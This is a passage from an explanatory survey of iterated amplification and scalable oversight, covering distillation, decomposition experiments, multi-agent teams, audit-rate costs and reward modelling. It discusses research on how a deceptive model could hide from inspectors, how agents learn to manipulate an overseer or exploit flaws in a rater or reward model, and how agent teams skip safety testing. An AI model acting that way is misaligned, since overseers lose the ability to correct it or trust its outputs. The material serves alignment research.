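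A commenter on *Prize for probable problems* set out what it would take to keep the total risk small over many rounds. If p₁, p₂, p₃ and so on are the chances of a serious failure in each round, the chance of avoiding one altogether is

(1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)…

With a constant 1% risk per round, the chance of getting through 100 rounds is 37%. If the risk starts at 1% and halves every round, the total stays below 2% however long the process continues. This is difficult to achieve because later models will face questions unlike any the earlier ones trained on, and the developers can't collect examples of those questions in advance.

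Christiano agreed that this was a hard problem, though he thought it easier than the alignment problem as a whole. He was less worried about ordinary mistakes, and thought it acceptable for a model to guess wrong about what people want as long as it treated the guess as provisional and did nothing irreversible based on it. He was optimistic that a model could learn never to make an irreversible mistake, but said this "might well be the diciest part of the scheme".

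Armstrong had little objection to distillation itself and thought that experiments would settle whether it worked. He doubted that "preserving alignment" was a meaningful goal, because a system may be safe only in a limited role. A spam filter is harmless as long as it can't affect which messages people send or receive. A[n+1] might therefore be as safe as A[n] on the old tasks but unsafe on the new ones, where it has more options and where developers need it to be safe.

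One commenter replied to Armstrong that the models are supposed to inherit corrigibility, a disposition to help the user, keep the user in control and accept correction, rather than a complete set of human values. A model that had learned corrigibility slightly wrong might still allow correction, which a model with slightly wrong values might resist. The commenter warned that this advantage could be "a mirage". Armstrong remained doubtful, having repeatedly tried and failed to make a strong form of corrigibility work.

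In the MIRI exchange, Yudkowsky asked how much imperfection the scheme could tolerate. A perfect imitation of a good person would be as good as the original, and one that differed only in being slightly less intelligent would be nearly as good. But an imitation that merely passes for human in conversation could have any fault that people can't detect. Each round makes an imperfect imitation of a system built from imperfect imitations, and Yudkowsky saw no reason to expect the result to remain good. He added that imitating someone exactly is harder than outperforming them. For example, it is harder to build a program that plays Go exactly like a particular master than one that beats him. A model able to imitate people this closely would already be powerful enough to be dangerous.

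Christiano replied that he neither expected nor relied on perfect imitation. He wanted to arrange the training so that a poor copy would be less competent but not harmful. This would require two further advances. The amplified overseer would have to look inside the weaker model and recognise when an action had a hidden harmful purpose. Developers would also need methods for preventing disastrous behaviour in rare situations. If either proved impossible, he wrote, he would be "largely convinced that I'm doomed".

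Hubinger proposes building such inspections into the loop. Whenever the developers update the system that the model is imitating, H and the current model examine the new model for deception, using tools that reveal its internal workings and trying to provoke bad behaviour. The inspectors are at least as capable as the system the new model was imitating, but the new model may have found a more efficient method and become more capable than that system. If it is already deceptive, it may be able to hide this from them. The inspection therefore has to come early, before a model has learned to conceal anything.

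Making distillation safe could also slow development down. A commenter on *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* gave only a 30% chance that a developer could build human-level AI this way in at most ten times as long as it would take without the safety restrictions. This was a personal guess, and the commenter knew of no strong evidence either way.

### Imitating the amplified system or earning its approval

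Christiano and colleagues trained X to predict the amplified system's answers, but they expected many important applications to use rewards instead. In those, X would propose an answer, the amplified system would grade it, and X would learn to get higher grades. Both versions use the same loop but give the model different incentives.

Suppose the task is to report on whether a new bridge would survive a flood. With imitation, H and the assistants write a report, and X learns to write the same one. With reward, X writes the report and they grade it. X can then produce a better report than they could have written, as long as they can recognise that it is better. But X, like any agent trained to earn high ratings, can also be rewarded for a report that only looks better.

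The two versions also respond differently to the overseer's mistakes. Suppose grades run from 0 to 1, and the amplified system gives a wrong grade at random 1% of the time. The average grade for any report changes by at most 0.01, so X still learns to prefer reports that are clearly better. An imitator trained on answers with the same rate of random errors may copy some of them. Now suppose the amplified system gives a high grade to any report that contains a particular reassuring phrase. X, trained on those grades, will learn to use the phrase, while an imitator is not rewarded for finding it.

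The same incentive can enter an imitation scheme by accident. Armstrong describes an H who runs several copies of the model on a problem and stops as soon as one produces an appealing plan. The next model learns to produce appealing plans quickly, and Armstrong expects the models to be very good at manipulating H after a few rounds. Rejecting models found to be corrupted may only favour those whose corruption is hard to detect.

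Hubinger also warns that a model that chooses replies for their effects might make them simpler and less useful, because the person reading them would then be easier to predict. He therefore suggests checking that the model is myopic, meaning that it chooses each answer by a fixed standard, such as closeness to what HCH would say, rather than by its effects. A myopic imitator would have no incentive to manipulate H. But a model trained only to imitate can't be expected to do much better than the system it copies, so its progress depends on how much H gains from dividing the work.

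## Does dividing a task among copies work in practice?

In their 2018 experiments, Christiano and colleagues used toy problems with an exact rule for dividing every question. Real questions rarely have such a rule, so tests on people and large language models show how well they can divide questions without one. Some of these tests also compare a group of copies with a single worker given the same amount of computing.

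### People who each see one piece

Ought (2018) studied whether people could answer difficult questions by splitting the thinking into small pieces, each handled by someone who didn't know the larger problem. It built an app called Mosaic, in which people asked and answered sub-questions recursively, as in HCH. It then built a second app, Relay, without that structure, to see how people would choose to divide the work. Andreas Stuhlmüller, who ran Ought, said the early trials were small and the participants already knew the research behind them.

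*Solving Math Problems by Relay* (Goldhaber and Evans, 2020) describes a relay game in which programmers took turns at a mathematical puzzle, each working for ten minutes before passing it on. One participant remembered a puzzle about prime numbers in which the team clearly needed a fast way to test whether a number is prime. Someone could write that test in ten minutes without understanding the rest of the puzzle. Other steps are harder to separate from the rest, and a newcomer has to spend part of the ten minutes working out what the others have done.

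Ought later switched from dividing up the work of answering questions to dividing up the work of checking an expert's answer. At one stage more than 60 participants were spending over 150 hours a week on its experiments. Ought (2020) reported a trial in which an expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was either almost certainly true or almost certainly false. Either way, the expert then built an argument for the claim from sub-claims and short quotations, and a second expert added quotations meant to rebut each step. Judges who hadn't read the review each saw a single step and estimated how likely it was to hold. The claim was rejected if the judges thought any step was probably wrong.

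Judges who saw only the claim guessed correctly for 20 of 51 claims, no better than chance. With two layers of argument, the method classified 34 of 49 claims correctly, or 69%. It accepted 10 of the 24 true claims and only 1 of the 25 false ones. But Ought chose the rule for combining the judgements after seeing the data, and two other reasonable rules gave 59% and 55%. Rejecting every claim would have scored 51%. The two-layer arguments took about 32 judgements per claim, for a review about a page long. Reading the review would have been quicker, but Ought hoped eventually to use the method on collections of books.

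One mistake involved a false claim that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world. The sub-claims showed that the film was political and that the reviewer was excited about its spread, but the excitement was about the film's artistic treatment of history. The second expert could rebut only with quotations, and no quotation could show that evidence was missing. Under one of the rules, judges accepted nine false claims, and in eight of those cases they had overlooked missing evidence of this kind. Some true claims failed because their support lay in the tone of whole paragraphs, which a few short quotations couldn't convey.

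### Summarising a book in pieces

In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), Wu and colleagues at OpenAI divided the task in a fixed way. A program cut a book into passages, a version of the language model GPT-3 summarised each one, and the same model then summarised the summaries until only one was left. The researchers trained the model on summaries people had written and on people's choices between competing summaries. The copies therefore learned to satisfy a human judge at every step, so they are closer to a modelled overseer than any of the newer systems described below.

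People could judge each step without having read the book, which saves human time in the way iterated amplification is meant to. The book summaries were sensible but mostly worse than human-written ones, with about 5% matching their quality. Many read like lists of events. A copy that sees one passage can report what happens in it, but may not know which details will matter 300 pages later.

### Language models that call themselves

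The newer systems use general-purpose language models that their developers instructed or trained to complete a task, rather than to predict an overseer. They can show whether dividing the work adds capability, but they provide little evidence about whether the result would follow a particular person's judgement.

In *Recursive Language Models*, Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025) keep a long text in a programming environment outside the model. The model at first sees little more than the text's length and opening words, then writes short programs that open parts of the text, call other copies to work on them and combine the replies. These programs do much the same job as the pointers in strong HCH. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) describes a stricter arrangement, closer to weak HCH, in which each new copy starts with only the question it receives and returns only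 its answer.

Zhang and colleagues tested GPT-5 with the smaller GPT-5-mini as its copies. The table gives scores out of 100 and the average cost per question.

| Arrangement | Search 1,000 documents | Classify and count nearly every line | Compare nearly every pair of lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 alone | 0 (text too long) | 44.0, $0.14 | 0.1, $0.16 |
| Text stored outside, no copies | 88.0, $0.44 | 36.0, $0.37 | 43.9, $0.69 |
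| One level of copies | 91.3, $0.99 | 56.0, $0.43 | 58.0, $0.33 |
| Two levels | 92.0, $0.55 | 56.5, $1.10 | 65.5, $0.33 |
| Three levels | 92.0, $0.51 | 58.0, $0.51 | 76.0, $0.39 |

On the search task, nearly all of the gain came from storing the text outside the model. An ordinary coding agent that kept the documents in a file scored slightly higher still, at 94.0. Copies helped most with comparing pairs, where a text contains far more pairs than one model can examine in a single pass. Adding levels raised the score on that task and still cost less than working without copies. The tests were small, with 20 questions about pairs and 50 about counting, so the difference between 56.0 and 58.0 in the counting column is about one question.

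Adding more levels of copies can also worsen results. When Zhang and colleagues used a different model, Qwen3-Coder, the counting score fell from 48.0 with one level of copies to 26.0 with two, while the cost rose from $0.61 to $1.03. The model often made programming errors, and so did the copies it called. *Think, But Don't Overthink* (2026), an attempt to reproduce the work, also found that deeper recursion lowered accuracy. In one run with two levels, a model spent more than twelve minutes on a single question and then printed pages of working instead of the answer in the required form.

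How well this works depends largely on how the model divides the question. Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 a set of long reasoning problems made of interlocking parts. It solved 38.7% of them alone, 50.6% with copies of itself, and 65.6% with copies and hints about how to divide the problems. On the mathematical problems, adding copies without hints cut the success rate from 26.0% to 5.6%, while adding copies with hints raised it to 32.0%.

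Models can learn some of this skill. Zhang and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, on 1,000 examples of a much larger model managing its own calls. Its scores rose by a median of 28% on tasks unrelated to the training examples, and it ran more than three times as fast. It learned to divide work much as H′ did in 2018, but from another model instead of a person. Without such training, weak models gain little in absolute terms. In *Solver-Aware Decompositions for Programming-by-Example* (2026), an 8-billion-parameter Llama model solved 5 of 200 programming tasks directly and 15 when it divided them up.

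### A million moves without a mistake

Long tasks raise a different problem, because even a small error rate per step makes failure almost certain. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) addressed this problem using the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. Leading models of the time, working alone, failed beyond five or six disks.

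Meyerson and colleagues gave each agent one move to make. The agent received the position of the disks, the previous move and a general strategy for the puzzle, and replied with the next move and the new position. For every move, the system kept calling agents until one answer was three votes ahead of any other. It threw out replies that were very long or badly formatted, because these were more likely to be wrong.

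If a single reply is right with probability p, and the winning answer needs a lead of k votes, the chance of getting all s moves right is

(1 + ((1 − p) / p)ᵏ)⁻ˢ.

This assumes that errors are independent and that all wrong votes go to the same alternative, which is the worst case for the vote. With p = 0.999 and no voting, an error-free run of 1,048,575 moves is practically impossible. Requiring a three-vote lead raises the chance of such a run to about 99.9%. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of moves, so voting remains practical even for very long tasks. If each agent had to make several moves at once, the computation needed would grow exponentially with that number, because whole sequences of moves would rarely match.

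The system solved the puzzle without an error. It needed at least three calls per move, or more than three million in all, but a small, inexpensive model was good enough. Meyerson and colleagues estimate that using it saved thousands of dollars compared with the other commercial models they considered. The model's errors weren't fully independent, and one move took 18 rounds of voting.

The experiment shows that errors need not build up over a long chain of steps if each step has one right answer and copies usually find it. Meyerson and colleagues distinguish carrying out a plan from having the insight to make one, and this experiment tested only the first, because they supplied the strategy. In preliminary work, they also had agents propose ways to divide a problem and vote on them, with promising results on multiplying large numbers.

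### Does the gain come from dividing the work or from spending more?

In Research, a feature Anthropic sells, a lead agent plans a search and gives parts of it to other agents, which work at the same time. According to Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025), a team with Claude Opus 4 in the lead and Claude Sonnet 4 doing the searches scored 90.2% higher than Opus 4 alone on an internal test. When asked to name the board members of every information technology company in the S&P 500, the team divided up the list and found the answers, while the single agent searched slowly and failed.

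The team used about 15 times as many tokens (the pieces of text by which developers measure and charge for a model's work) as an ordinary chat. A single agent used about four times as many as a chat, so the team used nearly four times as many as the single agent. In a separate web-search test, the number of tokens explained 80% of the variation in performance, and Anthropic says that teams work mainly because they help use enough tokens on a problem. The lead agent also had to learn to delegate. When it gave vague instructions about a shortage of computer chips, one agent researched the car industry's 2021 shortage while two others duplicated each other's work on current supplies.

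When researchers give teams and single agents equal computing, most of the teams' advantage disappears. In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026), one agent matched or beat five kinds of team on questions that require combining several facts, as long as it could make good use of the text in its context. In *At Equal Inference Cost, Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent* (2026), a team was only 1.5 percentage points ahead with the same number of calls, a difference well within chance. Even with two to three times as much computing, the team only matched the single agent.

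These averages combine very different results on different tasks. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team in 260 combinations of model, team and task, giving each the same limit on total rounds of work. On average, teams did 0.3% worse. But on financial analysis, a team with a coordinator scored 63.1%, against 34.9% for one agent. One member could study company filings while another read the news, and the coordinator combined their findings. On a planning task in the game Minecraft, agents working independently scored 17.0%, against 56.8% for one agent. Making an object there might take three moves in a fixed order, so assigning one agent to look up the recipe and another to check the materials only added messages.

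Teams used between 58% and 515% more tokens than a single agent, depending on how they communicated. They also tended to stop helping once a single agent could solve about 45% of a task. That threshold is rough, because the statistical model behind it explained only 37% of the variation in held-out results. If the pattern holds for newer models, dividing a given task will become less useful as single models improve, and any remaining gains will come from harder tasks.

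Adding copies eventually stops helping too. In one experiment in *Scaling Teams or Scaling Time* (2026), a team of three agents did better than a team of five. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) describes how to estimate from a small trial how many members of a team contribute independent evidence. If the members' errors are closely correlated, that number levels off as the team grows, and further copies mostly repeat what the others have found.

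A team's design can matter as much as the number of tokens it uses. *Stop Wasting Your Tokens* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that on GAIA, a test of general problem-solving, one team solved 50.9% of the tasks using 528,000 tokens per task, while another solved 60.0% using 128,000. Lin and colleagues then added a supervising agent to the first team but called it only when simple rules detected an error, a repetitive loop or an overly long piece of text. The team's token use fell by 30% and its accuracy stayed the same.

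### Careful agents in a careless team

Iterated amplification needs the assembled system to be as trustworthy as its parts. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) tested something close to this by giving the same job to a single Claude agent and to a team of nine agents running on the same model. The team's manager divided the job into eight parts and gave each to a programmer. The programmers shared a workspace but couldn't message one another.

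One job was to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The agents had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. Treatment cost $4,000 and sending a patient home cost $500. The 100 test patients included 28 with sepsis, so the program had to catch at least 27 of them, which would cost at least $1,445 per patient on average. The agents therefore couldn't meet both goals and had to decide which mattered more.

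The teams' programs caught a smaller share of sepsis cases than the single agents' programs did. The gap was 59 percentage points for Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, about 35 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, and only 1 to 5 for two weaker models. On a second job, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the other models' gaps ranged from 12 to 17. A developer therefore couldn't have predicted how a team would behave from the model's capability or from its results on another job.

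Srinivasan and colleagues trace much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem for somebody else. Teams were less likely to test the finished program on real data, and so less likely to discover that it missed patients. When they did discover this, they were less likely to fix it. These three behaviours accounted for 84% of the gap. The evidence was weaker for the news job, where the same behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one model.

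Asking the agents to review one another's work didn't reliably help, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems. A group chat helped in some cases. The most reliable remedy was to have the manager write a safety specification for everyone and to make one agent responsible for the safety of the whole program, with authority to change any part of it. For most of the models, this brought the team's safety close to or above the single agent's.

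The study is a limited test of iterated amplification because it covered only Claude models, and none of the agents had learned to answer as a particular overseer would. A faithful copy of Hugh might object where these agents stayed within their assigned tasks, but it could object only to harm it could see, and none of the lower copies in the bridge example saw the whole plan. Judging by the remedy, it may help to give a copy the job of checking the assembled answer and access to all the parts, which is easier to arrange in strong HCH than in weak HCH.

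### Do hard problems divide at all?

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, argued in *Rant on Problem Factorization for Alignment* (2022) that hard problems generally don't divide into parts that people can solve separately. Wentworth thinks finding a good division is a large share of the work, so Hugh can't treat it as a quick first step. Part of the evidence is that human organisations often struggle to divide work well, even though they have strong reasons to do so.

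Several of the results above fit this objection. Copies did well on financial research and on comparing pairs of lines, where the parts are largely independent, and badly on planning, where each step depends on the last. GPT-5.2 gained much more from its copies when researchers told it how to divide the problems. The million-move puzzle shows that a bureaucracy like the one Yudkowsky describes, whose members follow rules they don't understand, can be extremely reliable, but the understanding came from the strategy in its instructions.

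Defenders of the approach reply that small experiments with people can't settle the question. They never expected a handful of newcomers with limited time to solve the hardest exercises in a textbook. A realistic system would use far larger trees, store its answers and learn better ways to divide questions. Ought also chose tasks on which success would have supported a case for safety, so failure on them doesn't show that the idea can't work. This is a fair point about Ought's trials, but it's then hard to say which feasible experiment would count against the approach.

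Another reply is that a person who thinks about a problem for a hundred years also works on one sub-question at a time. The disagreement is then about memory and communication, which engineers can improve. The results for recursive language models give this some support, since access to a stored text accounted for most of the gain on the search task.

Training adds another difficulty because the model has to learn the sub-tasks as well as the original task. A critic of Christiano's proposal gave the example of predicting a property of a molecule. A neural network might learn to do this directly from measurements. An overseer who used physics to divide the question would need help with a quantum-mechanical simulation, which could be much harder to learn than the prediction itself. An overseer who didn't know the physics would first have to discover it.

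The reply was that the copies needn't follow the physics and could use any structure that makes the prediction learnable, including a rule of thumb that nobody can explain. But a rule that predicts well may still be unsafe to rely on, so the overseer would need a separate way to check it. That check would probably require the amplified system to reproduce or verify most of the network's implicit reasoning.

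## How much computing and human time does a modelled overseer cost?

Carefully checking a decision often takes far more computing and human time than making it. Christiano proposes using the biased coin described earlier to send a few random actions to the overseer, while the AI acts on predictions of what the overseer would say. He calls this counterfactual oversight. How much computing and human time it takes depends heavily on the audit rate, ε, the fraction of actions sent to the overseer.

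### Reviewing a random sample

Suppose Arthur manages a town's road repairs. Arthur acts on each decision straight away, and a random draw then determines whether Hugh will see it. If Hugh sees it, his rating becomes a new training example.

Developers usually collect and label training examples before they deploy a system. The examples can then go out of date, or contain a coincidence that the system mistakes for a rule. If every repair in Arthur's examples took place in summer, Arthur might never learn that Hugh objects to resurfacing a road in frost. In *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*, Christiano argues that drawing the examples from decisions Arthur has already made removes this problem. Any decision might become a training example and Arthur can't tell which, so if Arthur behaves well on the reviewed decisions, it should also behave well on the rest. Christiano thinks less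 demanding precautions are enough in most cases, but takes the method as a sign that very powerful systems won't make human supervision impractical.

Hugh's reviews can still miss rare mistakes. If Hugh reviews one decision in 100,000 and Arthur makes a certain kind of mistake 1,000 times, Hugh has only about a 1% chance of ever seeing an example. Reviewing a decision afterwards also can't undo a disaster, so Arthur has to predict correctly, before acting, that Hugh would object.

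Reviews give the predictor real answers to learn from, and they also keep the overseer in practice. *Human in the counterfactual loop* points out that someone who hears from the system once a century will have forgotten the job. This sets a minimum number of reviews per person, not per machine, so one overseer could stay in practice by reviewing a few decisions a day from a warehouse of thousands of machines. Christiano expects the firmest lower limit to come from adversarial errors, which are mistakes that fall exactly where they do the most damage. An agent might need very few examples to learn what Hugh likes, but many more reviews to rule out such errors.

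### How rare does a review have to be?

According to Christiano, if the overseer takes ten times as much computing to run as the policy (the trained model that chooses the actions), the system must call on the overseer for fewer than a tenth of its actions. At exactly a tenth, the reviews take as much computing as choosing all the actions, so the total doubles. Keeping the overhead to 1% would mean reviewing one action in a thousand.

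Christiano hopes for an overhead below 1%. He doesn't think safety depends on reaching that figure, and suspects society could cope if aligned AI cost 10% more than unaligned AI, or perhaps twice as much. He aims lower because designs with apparently minor inefficiencies often turn out to be impractical.

Christiano also hopes that the overhead will be additive, a fixed amount that doesn't grow with the difficulty of the task or the capability of the AI. Suppose Arthur needs 5,000 reviews to learn what Hugh approves of. That overhead is large if Arthur will make only 100,000 decisions, but trivial if he will make a billion. For the same reason, Christiano argues that even a very inefficient aligned system could be useful. A system that runs at a tenth of the efficiency of its unaligned rival could oversee a faster one that learns from it, and the developers would need to run the inefficient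 system only on the sampled actions.

### Reviews that lead to more reviews

During a review, Hugh consults copies of Arthur, and each answer they give is also an action that Hugh might have to review. The calculation below follows from Christiano's description but is not his own.

Let c be the cost of choosing one action, h the cost of Hugh's own time in a review, and m the number of calls he makes to assistants. If every call faces the same audit rate ε as an ordinary action, the expected total cost of an action is

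T = c + ε(h + mT).

T appears on both sides because each call to an assistant costs, on average, as much as any other action. Moving the T terms to the left gives T(1 − εm) = c + εh, and so

T = (c + εh) / (1 − εm).

Each review sets off an average of εm further reviews. If εm is 1 or more, the expected cost is infinite, so the formula holds only when εm is less than 1. For example, an overseer who makes 50 calls per review must review fewer than one action in 50.

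The table uses c = 1, h = 1,000 and m = 50, so an action might cost a thousandth as much as an hour of Hugh's time.

| Audit rate | Expected cost per action, T | Overhead |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 22 | 2,100% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2.1 | 111% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1.11 | 11% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1.01 | 1% |

Chains of reviews add a lot of overhead only at the highest rate. At the other rates, nearly all of the overhead comes from the first review. About 95% of the overhead at every rate is human time, because each review uses 1,000 units of Hugh's time and 50 units of computing for his assistants.

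A developer can lower the audit rate only as far as the predictor's accuracy allows, but the formula treats the rate as a free choice. It also omits the resources needed to train and run the modelled overseer. If Arthur had to run a prediction of Hugh before every action, and this took half as much computing as choosing the action, the overhead would be at least 50% even if Hugh never reviewed anything. Reviews also vary in frequency and length, since Hugh would want to look at a new bridge more often, and for longer, than a pothole.

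Even a low audit rate can require a lot of human work. At one review per 100,000 actions, a system that takes a billion actions a day needs 10,000 reviews a day. If each review takes an hour, that would occupy 1,250 people working eight-hour days. The reviewers also have to share the same standards, or the predictor will learn a mixture of different standards. The workload stays manageable only if the audit rate falls as the number of actions rises, as it would if the overhead were additive.

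### Does the agent need its own model of the overseer?

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has written about AI alignment since its early days, challenged the 1% figure in several exchanges with Christiano. Dai pointed out that rare reviews save Hugh's time, but Arthur still has to predict what Hugh would conclude after consulting his assistants, who are themselves making predictions about Hugh and one another. An AI with a careless overseer could skip this work.

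In a later exchange, Dai described how the loss might come about. An agent with a simple reward, such as the money it earns, can learn an accurate model of that reward and use it to search quickly through possible actions. If the reward comes from an overseer that needs ten times as much computing as the agent, the agent has room only for a rough model of it. That model takes up capacity the agent could have used for better rules of thumb about where to search. Each candidate action also takes more computing to test, so the agent tests fewer.

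Suppose the agent can use 1,000 units on a decision. If each test uses 1 unit, it can consider 1,000 candidates; if each uses 10, it can consider only 100. How much this matters depends on how the quality of the candidates varies. If quality follows a bell curve, the best of 1,000 candidates will on average be 3.2 standard deviations better than a typical one, and the best of 100 will be 2.5 better. The agent would then lose about a fifth of the benefit of searching by considering a tenth as many candidates.

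Christiano had already answered the earlier form of the objection. He thinks that even a fairly weak AI can recognise a policy that its overseer would approve of, such as acquiring resources while doing nothing the user would find terrible and leaving the user in control. Once Arthur finds a good action of this kind, Arthur should take it. Arthur and the copies have to work out the arguments for and against the action only if the draw selects it for review. Arthur should look for a decisive objection before acting, but any agent trying to choose well would have to do that.

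He also argues that the rating needn't be perfect. Let A(a) be the overseer's rating of action a, V(a) the action's real value to the overseer, and E all the evidence the agent has. If

expected A(a), given E = expected V(a), given E

for every action and all possible evidence, then an agent that maximises the rating makes the same choices as one that cares directly about the real value. The rating only has to reflect everything the agent is able to work out. Christiano finds this plausible because the overseer can spend hours, and hundreds of calls to equally capable assistants, on a decision that took the agent a minute.

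This second argument doesn't fully answer Dai, because it compares Arthur with an ideal agent that pursues what Hugh really values, which also needs a complicated picture of what is good. Dai compares Arthur with a rival that pursues something crude and easy to evaluate, like profit, and Arthur could match the ideal agent and still be slower than that rival. The argument about simple policies does cover Dai's comparison, and it is convincing for routine decisions, where a rough model of Hugh is enough to exclude the bad options. It is weaker for a choice between two sophisticated plans whose merits depend on details that only a long review would reveal.

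A two-stage search would recover some of the loss. The agent could use 900 units to score 900 candidates with a fast approximation of Hugh, and the other 100 to test the best ten with the detailed model. This works well if the approximation rarely rejects the best plan. Neither Dai nor Christiano offered measurements, so the size of the remaining loss is an open question.

Dai raised a related problem that no search method would remove. Arthur will sometimes be unsure what Hugh values, and Hugh may be unsure too. For example, if Hugh can't decide whether it is wrong to train AI agents with negative feedback, Arthur may have to avoid building many such agents, however useful they would be. Stopping to ask about everyday ethical questions also takes time. Christiano guessed that if people were pursuing his values with today's technology, asking a dozen or so questions would secure well over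 99% of what he cared about. He thought even a billion such questions might be manageable, though answering them would then become a significant human occupation. Dai expected hard questions to be far more common, partly because gathering resources raises many of them, including questions about fairness in trade and animal suffering.

### Would a 1% disadvantage matter?

The two also disagreed about how much a small overhead matters. Dai noted that in many markets the best competitor already makes a profit while the second best loses money. Because anyone can copy an AI, there may be few jobs for which a buyer would choose one that is only 99% as efficient as another.

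Christiano replied that a gap this small would be easy to offset. A government could tax careless projects slightly, require every project to pay for oversight, or provide free overseers. The gap would also take a long time to have much effect. He estimated that if careless projects controlled 10% of the world's resources and had a 1% advantage, they would control only about 11% by the time the economy had grown a thousandfold. He conceded that a 1% gain in productivity can raise profits by more than 1%, which makes this calculation less reliable.

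Dai doubted that a regulator could define an unsafe project, or tell from outside which projects were saving money on oversight. Dai also doubted the 1% figure. If Arthur invented an improvement to its own design, a cautious overseer might want an explanation that a person could follow, and producing one could cost more than inventing the improvement. Christiano answered that the overseer would demand such an explanation very rarely. An explanation that cost a hundred times as much as the project, but was demanded only once in 10,000 cases, would add 1% to the average cost.

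That answer depends on Arthur knowing, in the other 9,999 cases, which improvements Hugh would have accepted. If Arthur can't tell without writing the explanation, sampling saves only Hugh's time. Christiano accepted that a large loss of productivity would count as a failure of the design, so the remaining dispute was over whether the loss would be large.

### Getting more from each judgement

In many areas of machine learning, people label a set of examples once and many models learn from it. Hugh's ratings are less reusable because they apply to the answers that one model gave. When the model improves, it gives different answers, and Hugh has to judge those too. Christiano's *Efficient feedback* describes three ways to reduce the number of judgements.

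A **learned reward model** is a second model that learns to predict the overseer's ratings and then rates most of the agent's work, much as H′ stood in for the person dividing up questions. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) built a research programme around this idea, with economical training as an aim. Hugh can give scores or say which of two answers is better. Comparisons don't go out of date as the agent improves, but scores can, because an answer that deserved 0.8 last month might deserve only 0.5 beside this month's answers. The main weakness is that an agent trained hard enough against a reward model finds answers that the model rates too highly.

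**Active learning.** Hugh reviews the cases that would most improve the predictor, instead of a random sample. An agent can find such cases by keeping several models of Hugh and consulting him when their predictions differ. Suppose three models put the chance that Hugh would close a road at 60%, 50% and 70%, and the chance that he would keep it open at 40%, 50% and 30%. A cautious agent uses the lowest figure for each action, so it closes the road with probability 50%, keeps it open with probability 30%, and asks Hugh the remaining 20% of the time. If one of the three models is correct, the agent never takes either action on its own more often than Hugh would. As the models' predictions converge, the agent asks Hugh less often.

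Choosing cases this way gives up the guarantee that random reviews provide. If Hugh only sees decisions on which the models disagree, he will never see a mistake that all of them share. A developer could also have him review a small random sample. Christiano suggests a similar adjustment when decisions have very different stakes. Important decisions appear more often in training, and each counts for proportionately less. A major bridge decision might appear 100 times as often as it naturally would, with a hundredth of the weight each time.

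**Semi-supervised reinforcement learning.** The agent learns from many trials, but the overseer rates only a few of them. Let R be a cheap reward available in every trial, such as the money saved on a repair, and let A be Hugh's rating. The agent always receives R. In a random fraction ε of trials Hugh also gives his rating, and the agent receives an additional (A − R)/ε. The average reward is then

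R + ε × (A − R)/ε = A.

So on average the agent learns from Hugh's rating, even though he rarely gives one. Suppose a repair scores 0.9 for saving money, but Hugh would rate it 0.4 because it cuts off a school. With an audit rate of one in 100, the agent receives 0.9 in 99 trials and 0.9 − 50 = −49.1 in the hundredth, so its average reward is Hugh's 0.4.

A reward that jumps from 0.9 to −49.1 makes learning slow and unstable. Christiano therefore suggests replacing R with a prediction of Hugh's rating, A′. If A′ is 0.42, the correction in the hundredth trial is −2 instead of −50. His rule of thumb is to set the audit rate equal to the predictor's typical error, which keeps the corrections close to 1 in size. If that error is 0.01, Hugh would need to review one trial in 100.

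By this rule, an audit rate of one in 100,000 requires a typical error of 0.00001, which is far more precise than any person's ratings. A less accurate predictor could still work at that rate, but the agent would need many more trials for the large corrections to average out. The hoped-for 1% overhead is therefore more realistic for a finished system that needs occasional checks than for one still learning what Hugh wants. Another commenter worried that a few ratings don't contain enough information to identify what the overseer values, however cleverly the agent uses them. Christiano replies to such concerns that the agent can learn most of what it needs about the world from other data, and needs Hugh's ratings only for the information they add.

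### How far can expert feedback stretch?

Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, measured how much expert judgement these methods can save. They trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, to write short stories of about 1,000 words, and Claude Haiku 4.5 to plan the first experiment for a proposed piece of alignment research. A stronger Claude model acted as the expert and gave each piece it reviewed a written assessment and a score. A proxy, which was a copy of the weaker model meant to grade as the expert would, did most of the scoring during training.

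As a benchmark, Ye and Benton first let the expert score everything. This raised the expert's scores by 39 points out of 100 for the stories and 18 for the research plans. The table shows how much of that gain each of the other methods achieved and how many fewer expert assessments it used.

| How the proxy learned to grade | Stories (Qwen3-8B) | Research plans (Haiku 4.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Given the expert's instructions, with no further training | 8% of the gain | 39% |
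| Given a marking guide based on expert assessments | up to 35%, with 50 times fewer | up to 35%, with 30 times fewer |
| Trained on a smaller set of expert assessments | about 80%, with up to 20 times fewer | 100%, with 10 times fewer |
| Trained on a larger set of expert assessments | 100%, with 3 times fewer | 100% |

Without help from the expert, the proxy was useful for a few hundred training steps at most. After that, the writer's scores from the proxy kept rising while its scores from the expert fell. New marking guides did little to correct this after the first round. Retraining the proxy on assessments of the writer's latest work helped much more.

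The written assessments mattered more than the scores. A proxy trained only to predict the expert's score failed within 200 steps of every update, even with the larger set of examples. A proxy trained on the written assessments alone did as well as one trained on both. An overseer with little time may therefore do better to explain a few judgements than to score many pieces of work.

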